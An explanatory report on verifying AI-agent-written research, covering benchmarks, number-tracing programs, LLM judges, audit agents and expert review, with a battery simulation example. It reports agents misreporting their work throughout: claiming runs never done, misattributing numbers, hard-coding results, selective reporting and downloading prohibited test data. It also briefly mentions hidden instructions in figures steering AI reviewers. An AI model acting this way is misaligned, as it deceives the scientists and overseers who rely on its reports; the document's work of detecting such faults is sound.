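| The random seeds | A difference due to chance | The inputs, the program and the force field |
| The language model | Misreadings and coding slips typical of one model | An unclear question, and errors common to both models |
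| The simulation code | Bugs, unit errors and hidden default settings | The force field and the contents of the boxes |

**Reruns.** Wu and colleagues delete an agent's outputs, rerun its submission on a clean system and grade only the new outputs. This exposes a results file that no program produced. It would not by itself expose the exponential curves typed into a script, because the script draws the same curves every time. To catch those, a checker has to find the simulation's log and confirm that the numbers come from it.

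Three outside researchers reran Yang's 12 development problems on their own computers, and the results differed by at most 6%. They used Yang's code and problem files, so a wrong equation in a file would have produced the same wrong result all three times.

**A second model.** GPT and Claude come from different companies, but both left the density out of the methane equation, so comparing their answers would have made the false depletion look more credible. Models learn from much of the same literature and tend to choose the most common form of an equation, which is unreliable when the problem is unusual. A second model is more useful if it starts from the original question and never sees the first model's code or plan. Agreement then rules out a slip by one model. Ruling out a mistake that both would make requires a test such as switching off the reaction.

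The battery group could check its results with GROMACS, another widely used molecular dynamics package, using the same force field. Giving both programs the same arrangement of atoms and comparing the energy and forces would be a better test than repeating some runs and comparing D. The energy and forces involve no randomness and should agree to several digits, whereas with three starts per package, only a difference in D above about 0.31 would stand out from the scatter. If the energy or forces disagree, the group should find the cause before running anything else, rather than average the two results and hide the problem.

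Both packages would still start from the same boxes, so even perfect agreement between their results is no evidence that an agent put the right amount of salt in them.

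## Checking that the report matches the runs

A correct value of D can still end up in the wrong row of the report's table. Convergence tests and reruns won't reveal this, because nothing is wrong with the simulations. Somebody has to compare the report with the run record. Most of the agent-written papers in a recent benchmark failed such a comparison.

### Fifteen open problems, 135 papers

The 41-of-41 case comes from *Into the Unknown*, an October 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues. They recruited ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, who proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents attempted all 15. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, plus a list of conditions that the paper it wrote had to meet. The researchers could relaunch an agent for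 up to five rounds to review and improve its work.

The conditions fall into three groups:

- **Integrity:** the paper is honest. For example, its numbers trace to the logs, and the code does what the paper describes.
- **Completeness:** the required files are there, such as a plan dated before the main runs and a log for each random seed.
- **Sufficiency:** the results meet the standard that the scientist set for the follow-up.

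The language model GPT-6-Astra graded every paper four times. None of the 135 papers met all three groups of conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. A paper could fail for several reasons at once.

| Integrity problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code disagree | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
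| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method it compares against | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

Pass rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity conditions on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. None of GPT-6-Astra's papers disagreed with its code or contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The overall failure rate of 84% is therefore a poor guide to any single agent. It may also not reflect newer models, since EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, from 3 December 2026, still covers the original nine agents.

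Only one paper, by GPT-6-Astra, met both the integrity and the completeness conditions. Of the rest, 128 lacked adequate files or records. Some of these gaps are only clerical, but without a log for each seed, nobody can tell whether an average reported over ten seeds includes all ten.

Lee and colleagues found a third weakness besides lenient self-checks and unauthorised cuts in scope. In 34 of the 64 attempts they inspected, the agent identified an unmet requirement and left it unmet. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol found that its new method did worse than the existing one on the full dataset and on all three additional materials. It stopped improving the method and wrote the paper about these results. The scientist didn't get the method they asked for, but a reader of that paper could at least learn that it had failed, which a false claim of success would have hidden.

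### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

A number that contradicts the evidence may be invented, or it may be a real result attached to the wrong experiment. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) took 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark's papers and looked for the source of each in the agents' files.

Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Another 158 came from the result the paper described. A further 47 were misattributed, meaning that the value appeared in the files only as something else, and six had no source at all. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Typical cases were a standard deviation presented as a mean, the old method's score reported for the new one, and the result of one seed reported as the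 average of three.

In another case, a paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57. The only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a computing step took. That match could easily be a coincidence, so the paper's number may still have been invented.

Coincidences like this are common. When the researchers raised the last digit of real claims by seven, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, 87% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files, or 72% when long lists of raw data were ignored. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, about 38 to 46 of them would probably still have had a match. Finding matches for 47 is therefore weak evidence by itself that those numbers came from the runs. The better evidence is that most of the 47 fell into recognisable patterns, such as confusing a mean with a standard deviation, and only a few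 matched an unrelated line. The other six may not have been invented either, because some seem to come from earlier literature or from calculations that the agent never saved.

### Why finding the value is not enough

Finding a reported number in the run record does not reliably show that the runs support it. In the labelled samples, this search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It can't detect a misattributed number, because that number does appear in the files.

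It is also weak against invented numbers if the files are large. Suppose a run record contains 2,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the report gives its values to two decimal places. There are about 1,000 possible values, so the chance that an arbitrary one appears somewhere in the record is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

The logs of 18 molecular dynamics runs contain far more than 2,000 numbers.

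### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks what each matching value describes. It uses no language model and works in five steps:

1. **Collect the claims.** The program picks out numbers that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It stores the text around each number or, for a table, the row label, column header and caption.
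2. **Collect the evidence.** It lists the numbers in the result files and logs, together with their labels. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because an agent can type any number there.
3. **Find candidate values.** A recorded value is a candidate if it rounds to the reported number. For example, 0.87487 is a candidate for 0.8749.
4. **Score the context.** The program compares the set of words around the claim, C, with the set of words that label the candidate, E:

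   score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The top of the fraction counts the words the two sets share. |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in both, so a long, general label gets a lower score. The best candidate must score at least 0.12.
5. **Try decoys.** The program repeats steps 3 and 4 with up to ten slightly wrong numbers, which differ from the reported one by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last digit. It certifies the claim only if the reported number scores higher than every decoy.

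One paper reported 0.8749 as the entropy of half a chain of quantum particles. The best candidate was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38, and no decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as a result. The files contained 24 candidates, but the best was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the program did not certify the number.

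The context score and the decoys catch different errors. With the context score alone, 92% of the certified numbers were traceable, compared with 77% for a plain search without raw data. But this version still certified 19% of the deliberately altered numbers. Adding the decoys reduced that to 1.3%.

### A value from the wrong concentration

Suppose the battery example has low, medium and high concentrations, and the values of 1.00 and 1.20 from the previous section, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s, are for the medium one. At the high concentration, D is 0.70 for the first salt and 0.62 for the second. The writing agent copies the second salt's value from the medium-concentration row, so the report gives 1.20 instead of 0.62.

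If the standard errors are the same as at the medium concentration, the copying error changes the conclusion:

| High concentration | First salt | Second salt | Difference | In combined standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run record | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 | 0.7 |
| Report | 0.70 | 1.20 | +0.50 | 4.4 |

The runs show no clear difference between the salts, but the report shows the second salt as much faster. The reported difference exceeds both the usual threshold of 2.8 for three starts and the stricter one of about 4.0 for three comparisons. The group could choose a salt for its most concentrated batteries because of one misplaced number.

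A search for 1.20 finds it in the results file and raises no objection. The five-step program doesn't catch the mistake either. Say the words around the claim are "second salt, high concentration, lithium diffusion", and the label of the recorded 1.20 is "diffusion, second salt, medium concentration, mean". Each has six words. They share four, and there are eight different words in total, so the score is

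4 / √(8 × 6) = 0.58,

which is far above 0.12. If no other recorded value lies between 1.10 and 1.30, every decoy scores zero and the program certifies the wrong number.

The program never scores the right entry, because 0.62 doesn't round to 1.20. That entry's label would have scored higher, at 5 / √(7 × 6) = 0.77.

A safer check for this table starts from each cell's label. A short script finds the three runs with that salt and concentration, averages their values of D and compares the result with the report. It would find 0.62 where the report has 1.20. The battery group can do this because its checklist lists every run in advance, but a general program for papers on any subject has no such list.

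Better still, code can insert the values directly from the result files, so that no agent copies the numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that this would remove most of the misattribution they saw. The code could still read the wrong column, so the group should test it by changing one recorded value and checking that only the matching table cell changes.

### What it means when a number fails the check

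Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of these were traceable. That is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 97%. But it certifies only a minority of the numbers in a paper. Its results on papers that played no part in its development imply roughly the following for every 100 reported results:

| | Traceable | Not traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 |
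| Not certified | 44 | 33 |

The program thus settles 23 of every 100 numbers. Of the other 77, 44 are correct and 33 are wrong, so a reader who treated them all as false would reject more correct numbers than wrong ones.

A correct number can fail the check for ordinary reasons. The researchers looked at 37 that the program had missed. In 13 cases the score was too low, often because one sentence reported several numbers. In six, the files contained so many similar results that a decoy matched equally well, and in 18 a different entry scored higher than the right one. A number that the agent calculated while writing may not appear in any file. If the battery report states that the second salt is 20% faster at the medium concentration, someone has to divide 1.20 by 1.00 to check the 20%.

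A language model can help sort the numbers that remain. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. When both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. It therefore makes sense to run the program first, then use a language model to prioritise the other numbers for human review.

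The program doesn't check whole numbers, although papers often get these wrong too. The benchmark's judge found one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. So "18 runs" and "300 K" in the battery report need a separate check.

### How far to trust a model as judge

A language model, GPT-6-Astra, also decided that 114 papers lacked integrity, so that figure depends on how reliable the model is as a judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the graded papers again, with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, seven of which only Claude passed.

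Chance explains little of this, because each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again. The strict pass rule explains more, because a paper fails on integrity if it misses any one of its criteria, which averaged 17.6 per paper. If a paper has an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion, its chance of passing is 0.95^17.6 ≈ 41%. At 97.5% per criterion, it is 64%. A judge that is slightly more lenient on each criterion can therefore pass many more papers.

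The official judge passed 21 of the 135 papers. If Claude reversed the other verdicts at the same rate as in the 30-paper sample, it would pass about 50. This estimate is very rough, but it shows that a pass rate means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it. The finding that no paper met all three groups of conditions depends less on the judge, since nearly all of the papers also lacked required files.

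The two judges agreed more on the ranking than on the pass rates. Both rated OpenAI's agents the most reliable, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models. This is reassuring because the official judge is an OpenAI model that graded its own papers among others. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could be favouritism or, with so few papers, chance.

A judge can also miss problems because it examines only a few numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their tracing program on 99 of the papers and compared its results with the judge's.

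| Agent | Papers that passed integrity | Integrity criteria met | Numbers certified by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | None | 57% | 17% |
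| GLM-5.3 | None | 54% | 17% |

The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 about as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol, but the program certified far fewer of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers were traceable, so it may have looked mainly at headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly. The program left 86% of Opus 5.5's numbers uncertified, but they were not necessarily wrong. When the researchers read 14 of them, they found some that were traceable and some that the agent had calculated while writing. The figure for GPT-6-Astra comes from only four papers.

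Lee and colleagues also compared their judge with human experts, scientists who read anonymous follow-ups to their own papers. The judge's verdicts agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. They agreed with fewer of the comments on a paper's main weaknesses (80% of those the judge's criteria covered) and on its quality and impact (69%). But Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists whether the numbers matched the logs, so this agreement provides little support for the judge's integrity verdicts.

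People can also manipulate a model that reads the report. *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science (Torres, 2026), mentions cases in which instructions hidden in published figures could steer AI reviewers. Hidden instructions would not work on a script that compares the battery report's table with the results file, because the script doesn't follow instructions in the text.

### Right numbers, wrong description

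Rerunning the code can confirm a report's numbers without confirming its account of how the agent got them. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects by AutoSOTA, a system of agents that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. They couldn't check 92 of them, mostly because the data or the trained model was missing. For the other 96, they compared the report with the code and tried to reproduce the reported results.

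In eight of the 33 projects whose reported numbers were reproducible, the report didn't match the code, and rerunning the experiments alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

Of the 96 projects, 28 had at least one mismatch. The most common, in ten projects, was an algorithm that differed substantially from its description. One report credited a technique with reducing an error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique, so a reader who adopted the reported one might not get the improvement. Only one project had results typed into the code, and none had an invented dataset, which fits the finding that outright invention is less common than inaccurate descriptions of real work.

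The numbers that did not reproduce in 63 projects were not necessarily all wrong. In one project, the rerun scored 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24 because the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. Shen and colleagues classify this as a blocked reproduction, since nobody can tell whether the original number was right. Their automated auditor, ReAgent, found 23 of the 28 projects with mismatches but also wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68.

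In the battery example, the report might say that the script fitted the MSD curve from 2 to 10 nanoseconds when it fitted from 0.1 to 1 nanosecond. Rerunning the script gives the same D, so it won't reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to compare the fitting range in the script with the one in the report.

### Results that the report leaves out

Even a report that matches the run record in every number and sentence can mislead by leaving things out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found four faults in AI scientist systems:

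- choosing unsuitable benchmarks
- letting test data leak into the development of a method
- misusing the measure of success
- selecting results after seeing them.

Tracing a number to its source doesn't reveal selective reporting. For example, the battery pipeline's analysis agent might fit the MSD curve over five different ranges and report only the one with the largest difference between the salts. The reported values would be in the results file under the right labels, and the report would describe the fitting range correctly, but the reader would also need to know about the other four fits.

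Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents did many almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. After the evaluators removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Ding and colleagues found that 16 of their 24 systems (67%) disclosed how they selected results, and 17 (71%) released their prompts. The first figure is uncertain because a second coder agreed with the first coder on only six of ten systems. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code still ran. Shen and colleagues' experience with AutoSOTA suggests that such testing matters a lot, since nearly half of its public projects were impossible to check.

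As with the choice of force field, the run record should list every fit the agent tried and be kept where the agent can't delete anything. The report should state the result of each fit.

### Going through the battery report

Most claims in a simulation report are of a few kinds, and each kind can be checked against a different part of the run record.

| Statement in the report | What to compare it with | Mistake it can reveal |
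|---|---|---|
| "D is 0.62 for the second salt at high concentration" | The average of the three matching runs | A value from another concentration |
| "The second salt is 20% faster" | The ratio, recalculated from the table, and its statistical error | A wrong calculation, or a difference due to chance |
| "We ran 18 simulations at 300 K" | The cluster's log and the input files | Missing runs or a wrong temperature |
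| "We fitted the curve from 2 to 10 nanoseconds" | The analysis script that produced the final values | A description of an earlier version |
| "A second force field gave the same order" | The six extra runs and their results | Work that the agent planned but never did |
| "We used the standard analysis" | The log of all analyses | A choice made after seeing the results |

A script can check the first three rows. For the others, a person or a language model has to find the relevant file, but this is quick because the report has few such sentences.

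The check has to cover the final version. Agents often revise a report after a review, and an agent asked to shorten the text can change "no clear difference" to "slightly slower". The group should rerun the script after every edit and compare any changed sentence with the run record.

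## Review by human experts

A script can check that every diffusion coefficient D in the battery report comes from the right runs, but not whether D was the right quantity to compute. A lithium ion can pair up with a negative ion, and the pair then diffuses without carrying any net charge. The salt with the higher D may therefore carry less current. If the group wants a battery that charges faster, D is the wrong quantity to compare, and an electrochemist would probably notice this within minutes.

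### What only an expert can judge

An expert may also know that the method doesn't suit the material. Suppose the highest of the three concentrations is more than the solvent can dissolve at 300 K. In the laboratory, some of the salt would stay solid. The simulated box would probably stay liquid, because crystals rarely form within the few nanoseconds of a run. The pipeline would then return a normal-looking D for a liquid that doesn't exist.

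Even a sound result needs interpretation, because the choice of salt also depends on price, safety and how long each salt lasts in a battery, none of which is in the run record.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in a Stanford University system that analyzes data for scientists. In a genetics project, the system had to identify paralogs, genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related, although biologists use that label for many unrelated cell-surface molecules. In a study of home insurance in Florida, the system repeatedly went from describing survey data to making causal claims, and an economist had to correct it between rounds. Either mistake can appear in a report that matches its code perfectly.

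Judging novelty usually takes an expert too. Only 38% of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with an explanation of how ideas were checked for novelty. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers about them. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline verdicts for a workshop but rated their novelty low. The study concludes that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter.

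### How DiscoveryAgent keeps a record

DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, and each round usually tests one hypothesis. A director agent splits the test into queries and sends each one to an executor, which may write and run code or search the literature.

The system saves a checkpoint for every query, with the agents' conversations, the results so far, the draft report and the settings. It also saves the code and its outputs in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, and labels each version with its round and query numbers. A checker can then see what information the agents had, and which files existed, at any point in the project.

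Between rounds, the system can stop and propose several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan for testing it. The scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write a new one. The agents then work alone until the next round. In one project, an astrophysicist made 15 such choices while the system trained 190 versions of a model that estimates galaxy distances.

It is less clear how much these choices improve the results. In a task about protein mutations, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.551 when a scientist chose the hypotheses and 0.531 without one. But the version with the scientist also used a stronger language model for most of its coding, so the difference may not come from the scientist.

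Before choosing, the scientist can question an audit agent, a language model that took no part in the research but can search the whole run record. For example, it can explain why the system ran an analysis or find the code that produced a number. The standard version can read files but not change them. Another version can also repeat an analysis or run a new one, and it saves its work in a separate folder.

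Such a reanalysis weakened one finding of the genetics project. The system had reported that a group of genes contained unusually many potential drug targets. But some genes have more entries in the databases because scientists have studied them more. After an audit agent accounted for this, only the link with small-molecule drugs remained.

### False claims with and without the run record

To test whether the record helps, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on a project that classified variable stars. They used a language model to make 25 of them false, for instance by inflating a result, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. They then asked GPT-5.6-Sol to find the false claims, and repeated the test with five different selections of 25.

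They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged claims that really are false, with recall, the share of false claims that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor that flags one true claim and 24 of the 25 false claims has 96% precision and 96% recall, so its F1 is 0.96. F1 is low if either measure is low.

As an auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the run record and 0.268 with only the report. The lower score corresponds to finding about four of the 25 false claims if it raised no false alarms. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. With only the report, the auditor must therefore have missed most of the false claims, which is understandable because an inflated number usually looks as plausible as the real one.

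The record also has to be easy to search. The same auditor did worse on the records of two other systems. In a report by Kosmos, a research system available online, one falsified claim gave the data coverage in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the main summary pointed to another output for the true value. In the record of an ordinary coding agent, all three audits missed the removal of a warning that the model had been chosen and evaluated on the same data.

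Half the claims in this test were false, which makes high precision easier to achieve. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. In a report with six false claims out of 60, it would flag about six false claims and two true ones, and its F1 would fall to 0.83.

The planted claims also contradicted the record, so an auditor could find them by comparing the two. The auditor might not have objected to the "CD" families, because the system did group the genes that way. Queen and colleagues caution that the score doesn't measure whether the science is correct.

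### Eight reviewers with an hour each

In a second experiment, eight people reviewed a paper that language models had written about an unfinished run of the protein project. The paper contained 36 planted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. The researchers had left out errors that were obvious or nearly impossible to find in the time allowed. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups of four and gave each reviewer an hour.

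| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Of the four reviewers who had only the paper and code, one found a single planted error and the other three found none, for an average of 0.25. Code shows how a program would calculate a number, but it often doesn't show what the program returned or which version produced the figure in the paper. To find out, a reviewer has to locate the right script and data and perhaps rerun the analysis, which is hard to do for many claims in an hour.

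The paper's summary reports that reviewers with audit agents found 14 times as many errors as those without. One more match in the group without audit agents would have halved that ratio. If all four reviewers with audit agents did better than all four without, the benefit is probably real, because random assignment alone would produce that split only once in 70 times. But with four people per group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

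The comparison was also uneven because the reviewers with only the paper and code could not use any AI tools, although many researchers would now ask a coding agent to search an unfamiliar codebase. The result therefore combines the benefit of the run record with the benefit of having a language model. A third group with an ordinary coding agent but no checkpoints would show how much the record adds.

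Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, as Mahmud found with chip designs. Queen and colleagues have an interest in the system's success because they developed it, so an outside group should repeat the experiment.

Even with an audit agent, the reviewers found only about a tenth of the 36 planted errors, so an hour of review is far from enough to establish that a paper is sound. They also reported 19 findings that matched no planted error. The scoring counted only planted errors, so these findings could be real faults or false alarms. In one session, the audit agent raised a false alarm about a number and withdrew it after the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

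### Going back to a clean checkpoint

An audit also exposed a fault in the protein project, where the researchers had held back some measurements to test the finished model. An audit agent traced stored predictions in the autonomous version to a download of this test data, which the instructions had prohibited, and identified the round in which it happened. A model with access to the test data can score highly without being able to predict anything new.

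The researchers blocked known sources of the results, isolated the system's files more strictly, and reran the project from Round 6. They started from the checkpoint saved at the end of Round 5, which let them keep the five clean rounds. Later audits found no further access to the results. However, blocking known web addresses doesn't stop an agent from finding a copy of the data elsewhere.

Kosmos had also retrieved test answers from the internet, and Queen and colleagues excluded it from the comparison instead of rerunning it. They had less control over Kosmos because they used it through its online interface. Even so, readers comparing the systems' scores should know about this difference in treatment.

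In the battery pipeline, checkpoints would greatly reduce the time and computing needed to correct some errors. If the analysis agent fitted the wrong part of the MSD curve, the group can return to the finished trajectories and redo the fit in minutes. But if all 18 boxes contain the wrong amount of salt, the group has to return to the stage before the simulations and rerun them, using another 360 node-hours.

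### Reviews by outside experts, authors and workshops

OpenScientist is an open-source system that analyses biomedical data. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (*Nature Medicine*, November 2026), Roberts, Abrams and colleagues had experts assess its work on five cases.

The strongest evidence comes from cases that also compared the results with data or analyses the system had not seen. Its model based on blood proteins predicted survival in a group of patients hidden from it. Its analysis agreed with one that people had done independently, in a blinded comparison whose method was fixed beforehand. Its hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, held up in an outside group of patients, although the signal was weaker in randomised controls.

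In another case, the system proposed how tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, might affect the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. An expert can judge whether such a mechanism is plausible, but confirming it requires a laboratory experiment. None of the five cases measured what researchers would have found without the system.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model calls for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had already spent months on these questions, then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections, although the agent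 had handled all the engineering and started from reasonable hypotheses.

AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found. One agent was looking for a signal inside a model that would warn when new data differed from the data the model had learned from. After six candidate measures failed, the agent concluded that no such signal existed. An AI review objected that these failures didn't prove this, and the human expert called the conclusion "a huge leap". But the AI reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human experts recognised which faults were fatal to the paper.

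Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Lee and colleagues reduced this last risk by having scientists write the criteria before the agents started, but such criteria can miss a fault that nobody expected. This kind of review also takes days of an expert's time. *Closing the Empirical Loop*, which presents three agent-written studies of human cognition, also relies on structured expert review because there is no objective test of a manuscript's quality.

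Workshop peer review takes less of each expert's time, but reviewers examine the runs less closely. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the workshop success that Lu and colleagues later described in *Nature*. The workshop paper tested a change to how neural networks learn and found no significant improvement. Its average score of 6.33 placed it roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The reviewers liked its clear account of a negative result but wanted a better justification of the method.

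The developers inspected the paper themselves and found additional problems, including inaccurate figure captions and a possible overlap between datasets. Someone has to examine the data to confirm an overlap. Peer reviewers rarely trace a paper's runs this way, and Kirgis and colleagues note that even NeurIPS, a leading conference, doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS assigned some submissions to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can submit many generated papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

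### How many claims to check

An expert rarely has time to trace every claim in a long report, so a group may want to check a random sample. Suppose a report makes 60 claims, six of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 10 at random. The chance that a particular wrong claim escapes is 50/60, because 50 claims remain unchecked. If it does, the next wrong claim escapes with a chance of 49/59, and so on. The chance of missing all six is

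50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 × 47/57 × 46/56 × 45/55 ≈ 32%.

With 25 checks, it falls to about 3%.

| Claims checked | Chance of missing all six wrong claims | Average number of the six found | Chance of missing the error if only one claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 1 | 83% |
| 25 | 3% | 2.5 | 58% |
| 40 | Under 0.1% | 4 | 33% |

Checking a sample of 25 claims will usually show that the report has a problem, but it misses more than half of the wrong claims. When a check finds an error, the group should look for its cause and then check every claim that came from the same script or step.

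The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chance of finding no wrong claims in 25 checks rises from 3% to 24%. The reviewers who had only the paper and code recognised far fewer than half, so it makes more sense to trace 10 claims to the run record than to read 25 without it.

Checking a random sample of claims is a poor way to catch a single error that changes the conclusion. In the battery report, copying 1.20 instead of 0.62 made the second salt look much faster at the high concentration. If this is the only wrong claim out of 60, a random check of 25 has a 58% chance of missing it.

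The group should therefore check every claim that might change the choice of salt if it were wrong. These claims would include the six average values of D, their standard errors, the three comparisons, the temperature, the contents of the boxes and the part of the curve used for the fit.

Suppose there are 20 such claims. The group checks all of them, plus 15 of the other 40 at random. If four of those 40 are wrong, there is a 14% chance that the sample misses all four, but these errors would not change the choice of salt. A script should draw the sample after the report is final, so that an agent can't prepare the selected claims more carefully than the rest.

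### An order for the review

An expert should see the question and the planned method when the group approves the spending, because changing them is cheapest at that point. Once the report exists, the cheapest checks should come first:

1. **Scripts** compare the runs with the checklist, recompute the tables and check the units, temperatures and whole numbers.
2. **The tracing program and an audit agent** look for the source of each remaining claim. The audit agent gives the file and line for everything it finds.
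3. **A member of the group** opens those files for every claim that carries the conclusion and for the random sample. This person has to understand the run record but needn't be an expert on electrolytes.
4. **The expert** judges the question, the method and the conclusion, and settles any claims that are still in doubt.

The group should correct the errors from the first three steps before the expert starts. Otherwise the expert may spend the hour on wrong table entries that a script could have found, and never get to the force field.

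For the battery report, the expert could receive the original question, the plan and a page of open points. The page might note, for example, that the two force fields give different answers about which salt is faster at the high concentration, and that the result depends on which part of the MSD curve the analysis uses. It should also link to the relevant files and list the methods that the agents tried and rejected.

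It helps if the expert assesses the method before learning which salt came out best, because a doubtful method is easier to accept when it gives the expected answer. The expert should also separate faults that could change the conclusion from those that only need a correction.

If the electrochemist decides that the group should have compared the current each salt can carry, an analysis agent can estimate the electrical conductivity from the existing 18 runs, because their trajectories also record how the negative ions moved. That estimate is usually noisier than the estimate of D, so the group may need more starts to tell the salts apart.
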